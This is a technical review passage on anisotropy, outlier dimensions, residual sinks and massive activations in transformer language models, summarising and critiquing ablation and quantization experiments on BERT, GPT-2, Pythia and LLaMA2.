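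In English BERT, one dimension contributed 38.5% of the average cosine similarity. In the multilingual model, the largest contribution from a single dimension was between 2.5% and 4.1%, depending on the language. That is up to 30 times what each dimension would contribute if all contributed equally, but on English text the top three dimensions together contributed only 9%, so most of the anisotropy came from the other dimensions. No dimension was a major outlier in the multilingual model's average hidden state.

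Small offsets in many dimensions are enough to give unrelated words a high cosine similarity. Suppose each of 768 dimensions has a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 1. No single coordinate looks odd, since each is negative more than a quarter of the time. But the average cosine similarity is 0.58² / (0.58² + 1), or about 0.25.

*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found outlier dimensions in cased multilingual BERT, using the average of each sentence's hidden states as its vector. In layer 8, two dimensions contributed 0.39 and 0.16 to an average cosine similarity of 0.73. In the output layer, the average was still 0.61, but no dimension contributed more than 0.03. The two papers' findings on outliers differ, but both found that the last layer is anisotropic without depending on any one dimension.

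Other multilingual models fit the original claim very well. In XLM-R, trained on 100 languages, Rajaee and Pilehvar measured average cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.96, and one dimension contributed nearly 90% of this. So a few dimensions explain the anisotropy of many models, but anisotropy can also occur without dominant dimensions. Hämmerl and colleagues treat outlier dimensions as one form of a wider phenomenon, which seems right.

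### A shared mean and unequal variance

If every hidden state is rescaled to length 1, the average cosine between independently drawn pairs equals the squared length of the rescaled states' mean. This is because the expected dot product of two independent vectors is the dot product of their means. A high average cosine therefore always implies that the hidden states share a direction.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the length of the mean hidden state divided by the mean length of the hidden states. If all hidden states are equally long, the square of this ratio is their average cosine similarity, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.25.

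Anisotropy can also mean that the data vary much more in some directions than in others. *IsoScore* (2021) introduced a score for this, which is roughly the fraction of dimensions across which the variance is evenly spread. The score is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and near 0 when almost all of it is in one direction.

A small change to the earlier example separates the two. The large entry is now +100 or −100 with equal probability, instead of always 100. Half of the pairs then have a cosine near 0.93 and the other half near −0.93.

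| Large entry | Average cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 0.93 | Almost 1 |
| +100 or −100 at random | 0 | Near 0 |

IsoScore and average cosine lead to opposite conclusions about both sets of vectors. IsoScore doesn't detect a constant because a constant has no variance, while average cosine doesn't detect variation that is symmetric about zero. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) therefore argues that average cosine doesn't measure isotropy, though this is partly a dispute about what "isotropy" means. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both, using average cosine to measure how distinct individual vectors are and IsoScore to measure how much of the space the model uses.

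Even when there is no shared direction, unequal variance makes large cosines more common by chance. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what adjacent layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream at different tokens. The mean cosine was −0.004, so there was practically no shared direction. But the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because the additions cluster in around 500 to 800 of those dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, when it would be about six if the standard deviation were 0.016.

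### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

An older explanation is that rare words cause the high similarity. Training lowers the scores of all the tokens that did not come next, so it repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction. If this were the only cause, models that read and predict single characters should mostly not have the problem, since they have few rare symbols.

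Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that every character-based or byte-based model they tested was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic. In three speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four vision transformers were also anisotropic in at least some layers, while most image models built on convolutions (filters that slide across the picture) were not.

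Godey and colleagues then looked for a mechanism inside attention that could explain the anisotropy. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot products between queries and keys determine its attention weights. In an untrained BERT-style block, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, and adding a large enough shared vector to all the inputs made the weights more concentrated. In checkpoints saved as BERT models trained, the average query and the average key lined up in the same or opposite directions, and the weights also became more concentrated. Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may help a model focus its attention on particular tokens.

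This evidence is too weak to call anisotropy inherent to self-attention. The earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), claimed only that it "may be" inherent, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that it reports correlations without identifying causes. It doesn't show that sharp attention is impossible without anisotropy. One of its vision transformers, MiT, seemed to be isotropic, and another, ViT, had a low average cosine in every layer. If Ethayarajh's results for ELMo are right, anisotropy can also occur without self-attention, because ELMo uses recurrent networks.

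Godey and colleagues also report that in several models, anisotropy across layers does not correlate with the length of the mean hidden state, and they infer that shared drift can't always explain anisotropy. But the average cosine is the squared length of the mean after each hidden state is scaled to unit length, so anisotropy always involves some shared drift. Their test used the unscaled mean, which also grows when hidden states get longer. In GPT-2, one of the models without a significant correlation, hidden states lengthen with depth while the average cosine first falls and then rises.

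Machina and Mercer (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, and traced this to what the final LayerNorm learns during training.

A newer measurement seems to contradict them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last-token hidden states of different prompts and found an average cosine of around 0.8 for Pythia. These figures exclude the last layer, however, which may explain the disagreement. If LayerNorm's learned offset cancels the shared mean, LayerNorm will turn anisotropic inputs into isotropic outputs. Pythia would then be a counterexample for the vectors used to predict the next token, but not for the residual stream before them. The two papers may also have used Pythia models of different sizes.

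Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric theory of the role of word frequency in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They found that the embeddings of more frequent tokens moved less during training in Pythia and SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5. In their theory, this tight clustering hides the curvature of the underlying data, and training then favours a few flat directions. To test this, they fitted such directions to the models' activations during training and found that they captured an unusually large share of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, compared with control directions.

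This evidence concerns how weights change and doesn't establish that these directions produce the high cosines. The frequency effect also nearly vanished in EuroBERT, a multilingual model, where the correlation was −0.2 in one version and slightly positive in the other. Nobody has settled the cause, and there may well be several.

### Measurements on current models

Newer models are also anisotropic, but the degree varies widely. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured anisotropy in five model families, including Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the older OPT and BLOOM. The average cosine similarity exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and reached 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In the four families named here, it rose quickly after the input, stayed high for many layers and dropped sharply in the last two.

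*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also found average cosine similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen-family models. For Llama and Mistral models, however, the comparison that gave 0.8 for Pythia gave only about 0.2, and the value changed little from layer to layer.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that similarity in Llama models is fairly stable in the middle layers and rises again towards the last ones, where Qwen3's drops. In the same paper, altering a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model so that each token could also attend to later ones made the hidden states more alike, contrary to the hypothesis.

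Some of these differences probably come from the sampling. Averaging a text's tokens into one vector raises the cosine because it cancels much of their individual variation and keeps what they share. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.25, vectors that each average 20 independent tokens would have an average cosine of 0.87. The actual increase would be smaller because tokens in a real sentence aren't independent. The choice of positions also matters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens at the first position had a mean cosine above 0.99.

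### Cosine similarity as a test

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.9 indicates a close match depends on the model. In the middle layers of a Qwen3 model, hidden states from two unrelated texts may score that high or higher, but in a Llama model where unrelated texts average 0.2, 0.9 would be a close match. This matters because researchers sometimes cite high cosine similarity with a real hidden state as evidence that an edited or invented vector is realistic.

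The comparison needs a baseline from unrelated real hidden states in the same model and layer, taken at the same kind of position and with the same pooling. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts such a baseline before comparing languages. To put scores from different layers on one scale, we can also divide by the room that is left above the baseline:

adjusted cosine = (cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

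In the example with the constant entry of 100, the related pair had a cosine of 0.964 against a baseline of 0.929. The adjusted value is 0.5, which equals the similarity in the other 767 dimensions. When the dominant dimensions of real hidden states also vary, the two values won't match exactly, and standardisation is the safer correction.

A vector can be atypical even if its cosine similarity to real hidden states is well above the baseline. If hidden states are about equally long and the average cosine between them is 0.85, their mean has a cosine of about √0.85, or 0.92, with a typical hidden state. This is higher than the average cosine between two real hidden states, yet hardly any real hidden state would lie near the mean.

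If two unrelated hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.85, their midpoint has an even higher similarity to each of them, 0.96, and is nearly as long, so it would also pass a loose norm check. If their cosine similarity were 0.2, the midpoint would be much shorter and would probably fail the norm check.

A low cosine similarity is much more informative in an anisotropic layer than in an isotropic one. If hidden states from unrelated texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.85, a random vector's near-zero similarity to them shows that it lacks the direction they share.

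## Outlier dimensions and the effect of removing them

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is unusually large at many or all tokens. A few such dimensions can account for most of the cosine similarity between unrelated words, and removing them damages a model far more than removing other dimensions. Researchers have no common threshold. Some look for unusual parameters and others for large entries or high variance, so two papers may identify different outlier dimensions in the same model.

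### Zeroing two dimensions in BERT

Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned gain and offset for each dimension. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha et al., 2021) counted a dimension as an outlier if its gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this rule. The paper used a looser rule for BERT-large and RoBERTa.

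To remove a dimension, they set its gain and offset to zero in every layer, which makes that entry of the hidden state zero at every token. For two dimensions in 12 layers, this changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. They then measured the model's loss in predicting masked words in Wikipedia text. As a control, they removed the same number of other dimensions, chosen at random, and averaged the loss over 1,000 such choices.

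| Model | Outlier dimensions | Loss, full model | Loss, outliers removed | Loss, random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The rise in BERT-base's loss multiplies its perplexity by about nine. In RoBERTa, the factor is about 350.

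The damage also appears in models fine-tuned for a task. BERT-base lost 28 points on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 44 points on a test of sentence similarity. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4% when the two outlier dimensions were removed, and did not change when random pairs of dimensions were removed instead.

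When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outliers before fine-tuning instead, scores fell by only about 1.5 points on average, so BERT can learn these tasks without the two dimensions. Removing them after fine-tuning breaks the model because its other parameters have adapted to them.

BERT-base seems to depend on having large values in the same position throughout its layers, since their size alone doesn't explain the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the model's 24 largest offsets, regardless of position, along with the matching gains. This changes as many parameters as removing both outliers, but the loss rose only to 3.42. Zeroing the outliers in the last layer alone did little harm.

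GPT-2's layers don't end with a LayerNorm, so Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the feed-forward weights that write to a given dimension. Removing one dimension raised GPT-2 large's loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. They attribute this small increase to the model's size, but the edit is also milder than the one in BERT because it leaves in place whatever the embedding and attention blocks add to that dimension. Removing six dimensions multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

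### Entries above 6 and 8-bit rounding

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, encountered outlier dimensions while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it had entries with a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. They chose these thresholds for practical reasons. Handling entries of magnitude 6 or more separately was enough to stop 8-bit rounding errors from hurting the model, and the other two thresholds were set so that their smallest model would have a single outlier.

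The paper "LLM.int8()" looked for outliers in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-J, with 6 billion, had them in 62% of its layers and at 28% of tokens. A Meta model with 6.7 billion had them in all of its layers and at 75% of tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the Meta model had about 150,000 outlier entries, all in the same six dimensions.

The apparently sudden change with size is between two models from different developers. Among Meta's models, the one with 2.7 billion parameters had outliers in fewer layers and at fewer tokens than the one with 1.3 billion, so size can't be the only factor. Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the same figures against perplexity, found a smooth rise, and concluded that the change was not sudden.

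In the common 8-bit scheme, we divide the numbers by the largest absolute value, multiply by 127 and round to the nearest integer. Ordinary entries in these models lie between about −3.5 and 3.5. If 3.5 is the largest value, the steps between representable numbers are about 0.03 wide. If one entry is 60, the steps are 0.47 wide, so the ordinary entries are rounded to only 15 of the 255 available values, and any entry between −0.24 and 0.24 becomes zero.

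Giving each token its own scale doesn't help, because most tokens have an outlier. With the simplest 8-bit scheme, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's under the same scheme. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and rounded everything else to 8 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45.

Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. The largest attention weight fell from an average of about 40% to about 20%, so attention became much less concentrated. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by only 0.1%.

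This control, like the one in BERT, matches the number of dimensions but not the size of the change. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most common outlier appears at about 73% of tokens, with a median of −58. Zeroing it typically moves the entry by about 58 at those tokens, whereas zeroing an ordinary dimension moves an entry by 3.5 at most, usually to a value that is common in that dimension. A fairer comparison would replace the outlier with its average, or move random dimensions equally far. The zeroing experiments show that these models depend on the outliers, but not how much information the outliers carry.

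### Why an outlier on one axis is surprising

The architecture of a pre-norm transformer hardly distinguishes one coordinate from another. Suppose we rotate all the hidden states by the same rotation Q. We can do this by applying Q to the embeddings and to everything the blocks add, and adjusting the weights that read the stream to undo it. Rotation preserves length, so the normalisation divides by the same number as before:

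RMSNorm(Qh) = Q · RMSNorm(h), if the gain is the same for all coordinates

If the gains differ, we can first absorb them into the weights that multiply the normalised vector. The rotated model then makes exactly the same predictions. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but this singles out only the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which isn't a coordinate axis.

The rotated model would have the same norms and cosine similarities, but almost certainly no outlier dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation would spread an entry of 60 across all the coordinates, with a typical magnitude of 60/√4,096, or about 0.94, too small to stand out among ordinary entries.

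An explanation of outlier dimensions has to cover both why hidden states have a large component in a shared direction and why that direction coincides with a coordinate axis. The particular axis seems arbitrary, since Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outliers in two published versions of BERT-base have different positions and signs.

### Positional embeddings

According to Puccetti and colleagues, Luo and colleagues attributed BERT's outliers to positional embeddings, the vectors that older models add to mark each token's place in the text. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the relevant entries of BERT's input embeddings, including the positional ones, and the outliers still appeared in later layers. This shows that the trained model doesn't need positional embeddings to produce outliers, though they could have influenced where the outliers formed during training.

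Outlier dimensions also appear in models that add no positional vectors to the residual stream, so these vectors can't be the general cause. GPT-J, which instead encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention heads, has six outlier dimensions. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models with and without positional information and found that the extreme values were about as pronounced without it.

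### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of a token's outlier entries in BERT correlates with how often the token occurred in the training data, much more strongly than the size of its entries in random dimensions does. The correlation for dimension 381 peaks in the middle layers, where removing it also does the most harm. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in early layers, but removal does the most harm in late ones. With both dimensions removed, BERT predicts common words too often.

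One experiment tested for causation by training three 8-layer BERT models from the same starting weights. The first model's training text had a separator token after every sentence. The second model's text had one only after every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. In the third model's text, random rare tokens replaced many occurrences of common ones.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | After removing the most damaging outlier |
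|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after each 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model supports the frequency explanation, because flattening the frequencies almost eliminated the damage. But the replacement also corrupted the text and produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the effect. The second model is evidence against that explanation, because making the most frequent special token rarer more than doubled the damage. They suggest this may be because the model then relied on one outlier instead of two.

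Skewed word frequencies also can't be necessary for outlier dimensions to form, because Puccetti and colleagues found outliers in a Vision Transformer, which reads image patches and has no vocabulary. Removing two dimensions cut the model's accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

Word frequency could explain why hidden states have a large shared component whose size varies between common and rare words. But it can't explain why that component lies along a coordinate axis, because rotating the model wouldn't change the training data.

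### Task knowledge

Another proposal is that outlier dimensions encode knowledge specific to a task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) defines them as dimensions with at least five times the average variance, so a dimension with a large constant value would not count.

One study fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, then classified each sentence only by whether its value in the highest-variance dimension was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this scored 79.7% on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. In BERT, it scored 69.4%, compared with 83.6%. Pythia-410M's results varied widely by task. The single dimension matched the full model's 91.4% on one task but scored 47.7%, worse than guessing, on another.

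High-variance dimensions can therefore hold the answer to a task in some models. But fine-tuning may partly cause the high variance, since it pushes the two classes apart, and any dimension in which they end up far apart will have a high variance. The outliers also exist before fine-tuning, and BERT recovers most of its performance when it learns a task without them. Fine-tuning seems to use these dimensions for task knowledge, but that doesn't explain how they arise.

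### The Adam optimiser

Training is one place where the coordinate axes matter. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. On its first step, it moves every parameter by almost the same amount, however unequal the gradients. With two parameters, this step always points along a diagonal between the axes. Rotating the coordinates before the step and back afterwards would usually change its direction. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves along the gradient itself, so it has no preferred axes.

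Low-precision arithmetic also depends on the axes, but Kaul and colleagues report that a 2023 blog post by Elhage and colleagues ruled it out as the cause. To test whether Adam was the cause, they used a modified version called OrthoAdam. At the start of training, OrthoAdam draws a random rotation for each parameter tensor. At each step, it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The update keeps Adam's scaling but no longer favours the model's own axes.

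Outliers were measured by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is about 3 for Gaussian entries and close to the number of dimensions if a single entry dominates. The GPT-2 models in the table all have 130 million parameters and use a modified softmax that lets attention heads attend to nothing, which largely removes attention sinks.

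| Optimiser | Normalisation gain | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

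RMSProp, like Adam, scales each parameter separately. The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam with a single gain is the best evidence on why outliers lie on an axis, because the two models differ only in the coordinates the optimiser uses and have almost the same perplexity.

In these experiments, outliers appeared when either the optimiser or the normalisation treated coordinates separately, and disappeared only when neither did. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause, but the last row of their results weakens this claim, because outliers return under the rotated optimiser when the normalisation gives each coordinate its own gain.

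They also claim that outlier dimensions and attention to the first token are unrelated. In GPT-2, the rotated optimiser alone reduced kurtosis at later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2. But in a Llama-style model of the same size, it had almost no effect on its own (170.0 to 169.5), and kurtosis fell to 6.9 only when they combined it with the modified softmax. The two phenomena seem to interact, at least in that model.

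Another limitation of kurtosis is that it depends on the axes, so it can't distinguish a model without a large shared component from one that spreads the component over all coordinates. In the comparison with a single gain, the largest entry fell from 432 under Adam to 43.5 under OrthoAdam. A vector of 768 Gaussian entries whose largest is 43.5 would have a norm of up to about 370, so the two models' hidden states may have had similar norms. We would need the cosine similarities between hidden states to know whether OrthoAdam removed the shared component.

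### Residual sinks in current models

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four recent open models: Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They found that all four have a few fixed dimensions with large values at most tokens. They call these dimensions residual sinks and identified them from activations averaged over layers, without a numerical threshold.

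Each attention head in GPT-OSS has a learned term that absorbs spare attention. Qiu and colleagues found residual sinks in the model but no massive activations and no attention sinks on real tokens, so residual sinks can't be merely a side effect of the other two. A count for LLaMA2-7B in the next section also shows that outlier dimensions are distinct from massive activations, though both can occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also large at most other tokens.

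Qiu and colleagues propose that residual sinks control the scale of the other entries. RMSNorm divides every entry by the vector's root mean square, so one very large entry makes all the others smaller. The large entry itself hardly reaches the next block if the normalisation has a tiny gain in that dimension. In one of their models, dimension 304 was the residual sink, and its gain went as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1.

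Let r be the size of the outlier entry divided by the norm of the hidden state, and ε the outlier's gain relative to the largest gain. They prove that

RMS(output) ≤ largest gain · √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

When ε is tiny, the limit falls towards zero as r approaches 1. For example, suppose we add one outlier to a hidden state with 4,096 entries and a root mean square of 1. Normalisation then shrinks the other entries to 71% of their original size if the outlier is 64, and to 45% if it is 128.

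This suggests another reason why zero ablation is so destructive. Setting the outlier of 128 to zero would make every other coordinate the next block reads 2.2 times larger. Replacing the outlier with its average would roughly preserve the scale, if its size varies little between tokens.

The account could also explain why the outlier lies on an axis. A per-coordinate gain can suppress one coordinate but not a direction spread over all of them. This is consistent with outliers returning in Kaul and colleagues' model with the rotated optimiser and separate gains.

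The idea that normalisation gains suppress outlier dimensions fits older models less well. The outliers that spoiled 8-bit rounding were in the vectors entering the matrix multiplications. In a pre-norm model, most of these vectors have already been normalised, so the gains had not suppressed the outliers. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found outliers in exactly the dimensions where the normalisation parameters were unusually large. Outlier dimensions may well have different roles in different models.

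### Training with smaller outliers

Qiu and colleagues tested their account by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Some models had gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned factor and greatly reduces attention sinks and massive activations. The researchers clipped hidden states at various limits, or added one of two modules. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant just before normalisation. GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate after normalisation by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the token.

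| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary attention, clipped at 100 | – | Training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude from the clipping results that residual sinks contribute to performance. With gated attention, however, clipping at 10 worsens the result by only 0.003, and they don't report how much results vary between training runs. Clipping also limits only the absolute size of an entry, so a pre-norm model can shrink its whole stream and keep an outlier that is just as dominant. The experiment may therefore not have removed the outlier's control over the scale of the other entries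 after normalization.

Replacing RMSNorm with a function that acts on each entry separately removes the outliers. In a model with ordinary attention, this reduced the largest activation to 73, but training failed at the usual learning rate, and at a lower one the loss was 2.216. Removing normalisation also changes much else about training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of removing outliers. Adding gates to the attention and after the replacement function lowered the loss to 1.969.

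The gating experiments are more convincing. If the model uses outliers to adjust scale, giving it another way to do so should make them smaller. GatedNorm did reduce the residual sinks, without clipping anything. A version with a single factor per token, which can change only the overall scale, reduced them to a similar extent. That version's loss stayed close to the baseline, so GatedNorm's lower loss probably comes from adjusting coordinates individually rather than from smaller outliers.

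PreAffine moves the outlier out of the hidden state and into the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, the persistent large values in dimension 304 disappeared, and the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. But multiplying by the learned constants recreates an outlier just before the normalisation. After 4-bit rounding, the average benchmark score fell by 2.8 points with PreAffine, compared with 1.5 points without it and 1.2 points with GatedNorm.

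Qiu and colleagues ran these experiments on models they trained themselves, so the role of the residual sinks in GPT-OSS is an extrapolation. The experiments also do not show why a model needs to rescale its hidden states. If the outlier always had the same ratio to the other entries, smaller gains could have the same effect, so the explanation requires the ratio to vary usefully between tokens.

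## Setting four activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B

A massive activation is a single entry in a hidden state, much larger than the values in an outlier dimension, which is large at many tokens. Most hidden states have no massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured these entries in a range of open models and then edited them. Setting four of them to zero at one layer made LLaMA2-7B useless as a language model, but setting the same four to their average values changed almost nothing.

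### Size and location

Sun and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, through the model and recorded the hidden states after every layer. They count an entry as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens of the text at that layer.

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Top 1% | Median |
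|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

For a text of 4,096 tokens, each layer of LLaMA2-7B has about 16.8 million activations, and at most four are massive. They occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If the text has neither, only the first token has them. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Other models, including Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMA2-70B, also have them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

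These experiments left out the special marker that usually starts a Llama text, so the first token was an ordinary word. Adding the marker didn't change the affected positions or dimensions in the two smaller LLaMA2 models.

In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear in a single step at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. (The next section covers how they arise.)

Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if, in more than 90 of the 100 sequences, it met the thresholds from the work on 8-bit rounding. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none contained massive activations.

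The thresholds partly explain this, because they require large values at more than 6% of tokens. Two of 4,096 tokens is only 0.05%, so massive activations alone could never make a dimension an outlier. The result still shows that dimensions 1415 and 2533 are mostly unremarkable at other tokens, so a search for outlier dimensions would miss the most extreme entries in the model.

### Zero or the average

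Sun and colleagues edited the massive activations at the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), then ran the remaining layers as usual. The table shows perplexity on three sets of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
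| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their means | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their means | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

The edited models scored no better than guessing, which would average about 40% because three of the five tests offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four.

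Perplexity is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs, which can happen through rounding. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and got a perplexity of about 8,100 on WikiText rather than infinity. Both results indicate very poor prediction, since giving all 32,000 tokens equal probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000.

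As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of median-sized entries, which did no harm. Like the controls for outlier dimensions, this one matches the number of edits but not their size. Zeroing a median-sized entry changes it by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by more than 2,000.

Setting the entries to their means is a better comparison. The largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so this edit will often change it by 100 or more. That is hundreds of times larger than any change in the control, yet it is still harmless.

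The means came from RedPajama, while the perplexity tests used other texts. If a mean computed in advance works as well as the value the model computes for each text, the difference between them doesn't affect the predictions. The activation then acts like a bias, the fixed term b in a layer that computes Wx + b. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are fixed but important biases.

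This claim applies only to the size of the entries. Their location can vary with the text, because it depends partly on where the first full stop falls, and the edit put the mean only where a massive activation already was.

The result also depends on which tokens are averaged. Mean ablation is mild only if the average comes from comparable tokens, but it often uses all positions. In LLaMA2-7B, if an entry is near 2,557 at one token and near 800 at another, its average over 4,096 tokens would be about 1. Replacing the massive activation with 1 would be practically the same as setting it to zero.

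### The effect of RMSNorm

The two largest entries in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507, and almost certainly belong to the same token. Sun and colleagues show that the two tokens with massive activations are nearly identical after normalisation, so a dimension must have the same sign at both. Since these two entries have opposite signs, they must be in different dimensions. If each token has one large entry in each dimension, the ratio between the two entries should be about the same for both tokens. The sizes in the first table fit this, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

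The other 4,094 entries contribute almost nothing to the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, so

RMS ≈ √((2,557² + 1,507²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.4

Before the learned gain is applied, RMSNorm turns the two large entries into 55.1 and −32.5, and an entry of 0.2 into 0.004. At an ordinary token with a root mean square of 0.3, an entry of 0.2 would become about 0.7. The next block therefore receives a vector with two large entries and very small values elsewhere, whatever the token was.

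This also explains why the exact values hardly matter. Their standard deviations are 141 and 83, both 5.5% of the mean, so the two entries probably rise and fall together, and normalisation removes any factor they share. Even if only the larger one rose by a standard deviation, the normalised values would just change from 55.1 to 55.9 and from −32.5 to −31.2. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in the same model that the hidden states of these tokens differ before the block that adds the large values, but point in nearly the same direction afterwards.

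Setting the two large entries to zero leaves only the small ones to determine the root mean square. Normalisation then inflates them, by a factor that depends on their sizes:

| The other 4,094 entries | New RMS | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.2 in magnitude | 0.2 | 232 |
| Gaussian, with a median magnitude of 0.2 | 0.3 | About 155 |
| Mostly small, but one is 157 | 2.5 | 19 |

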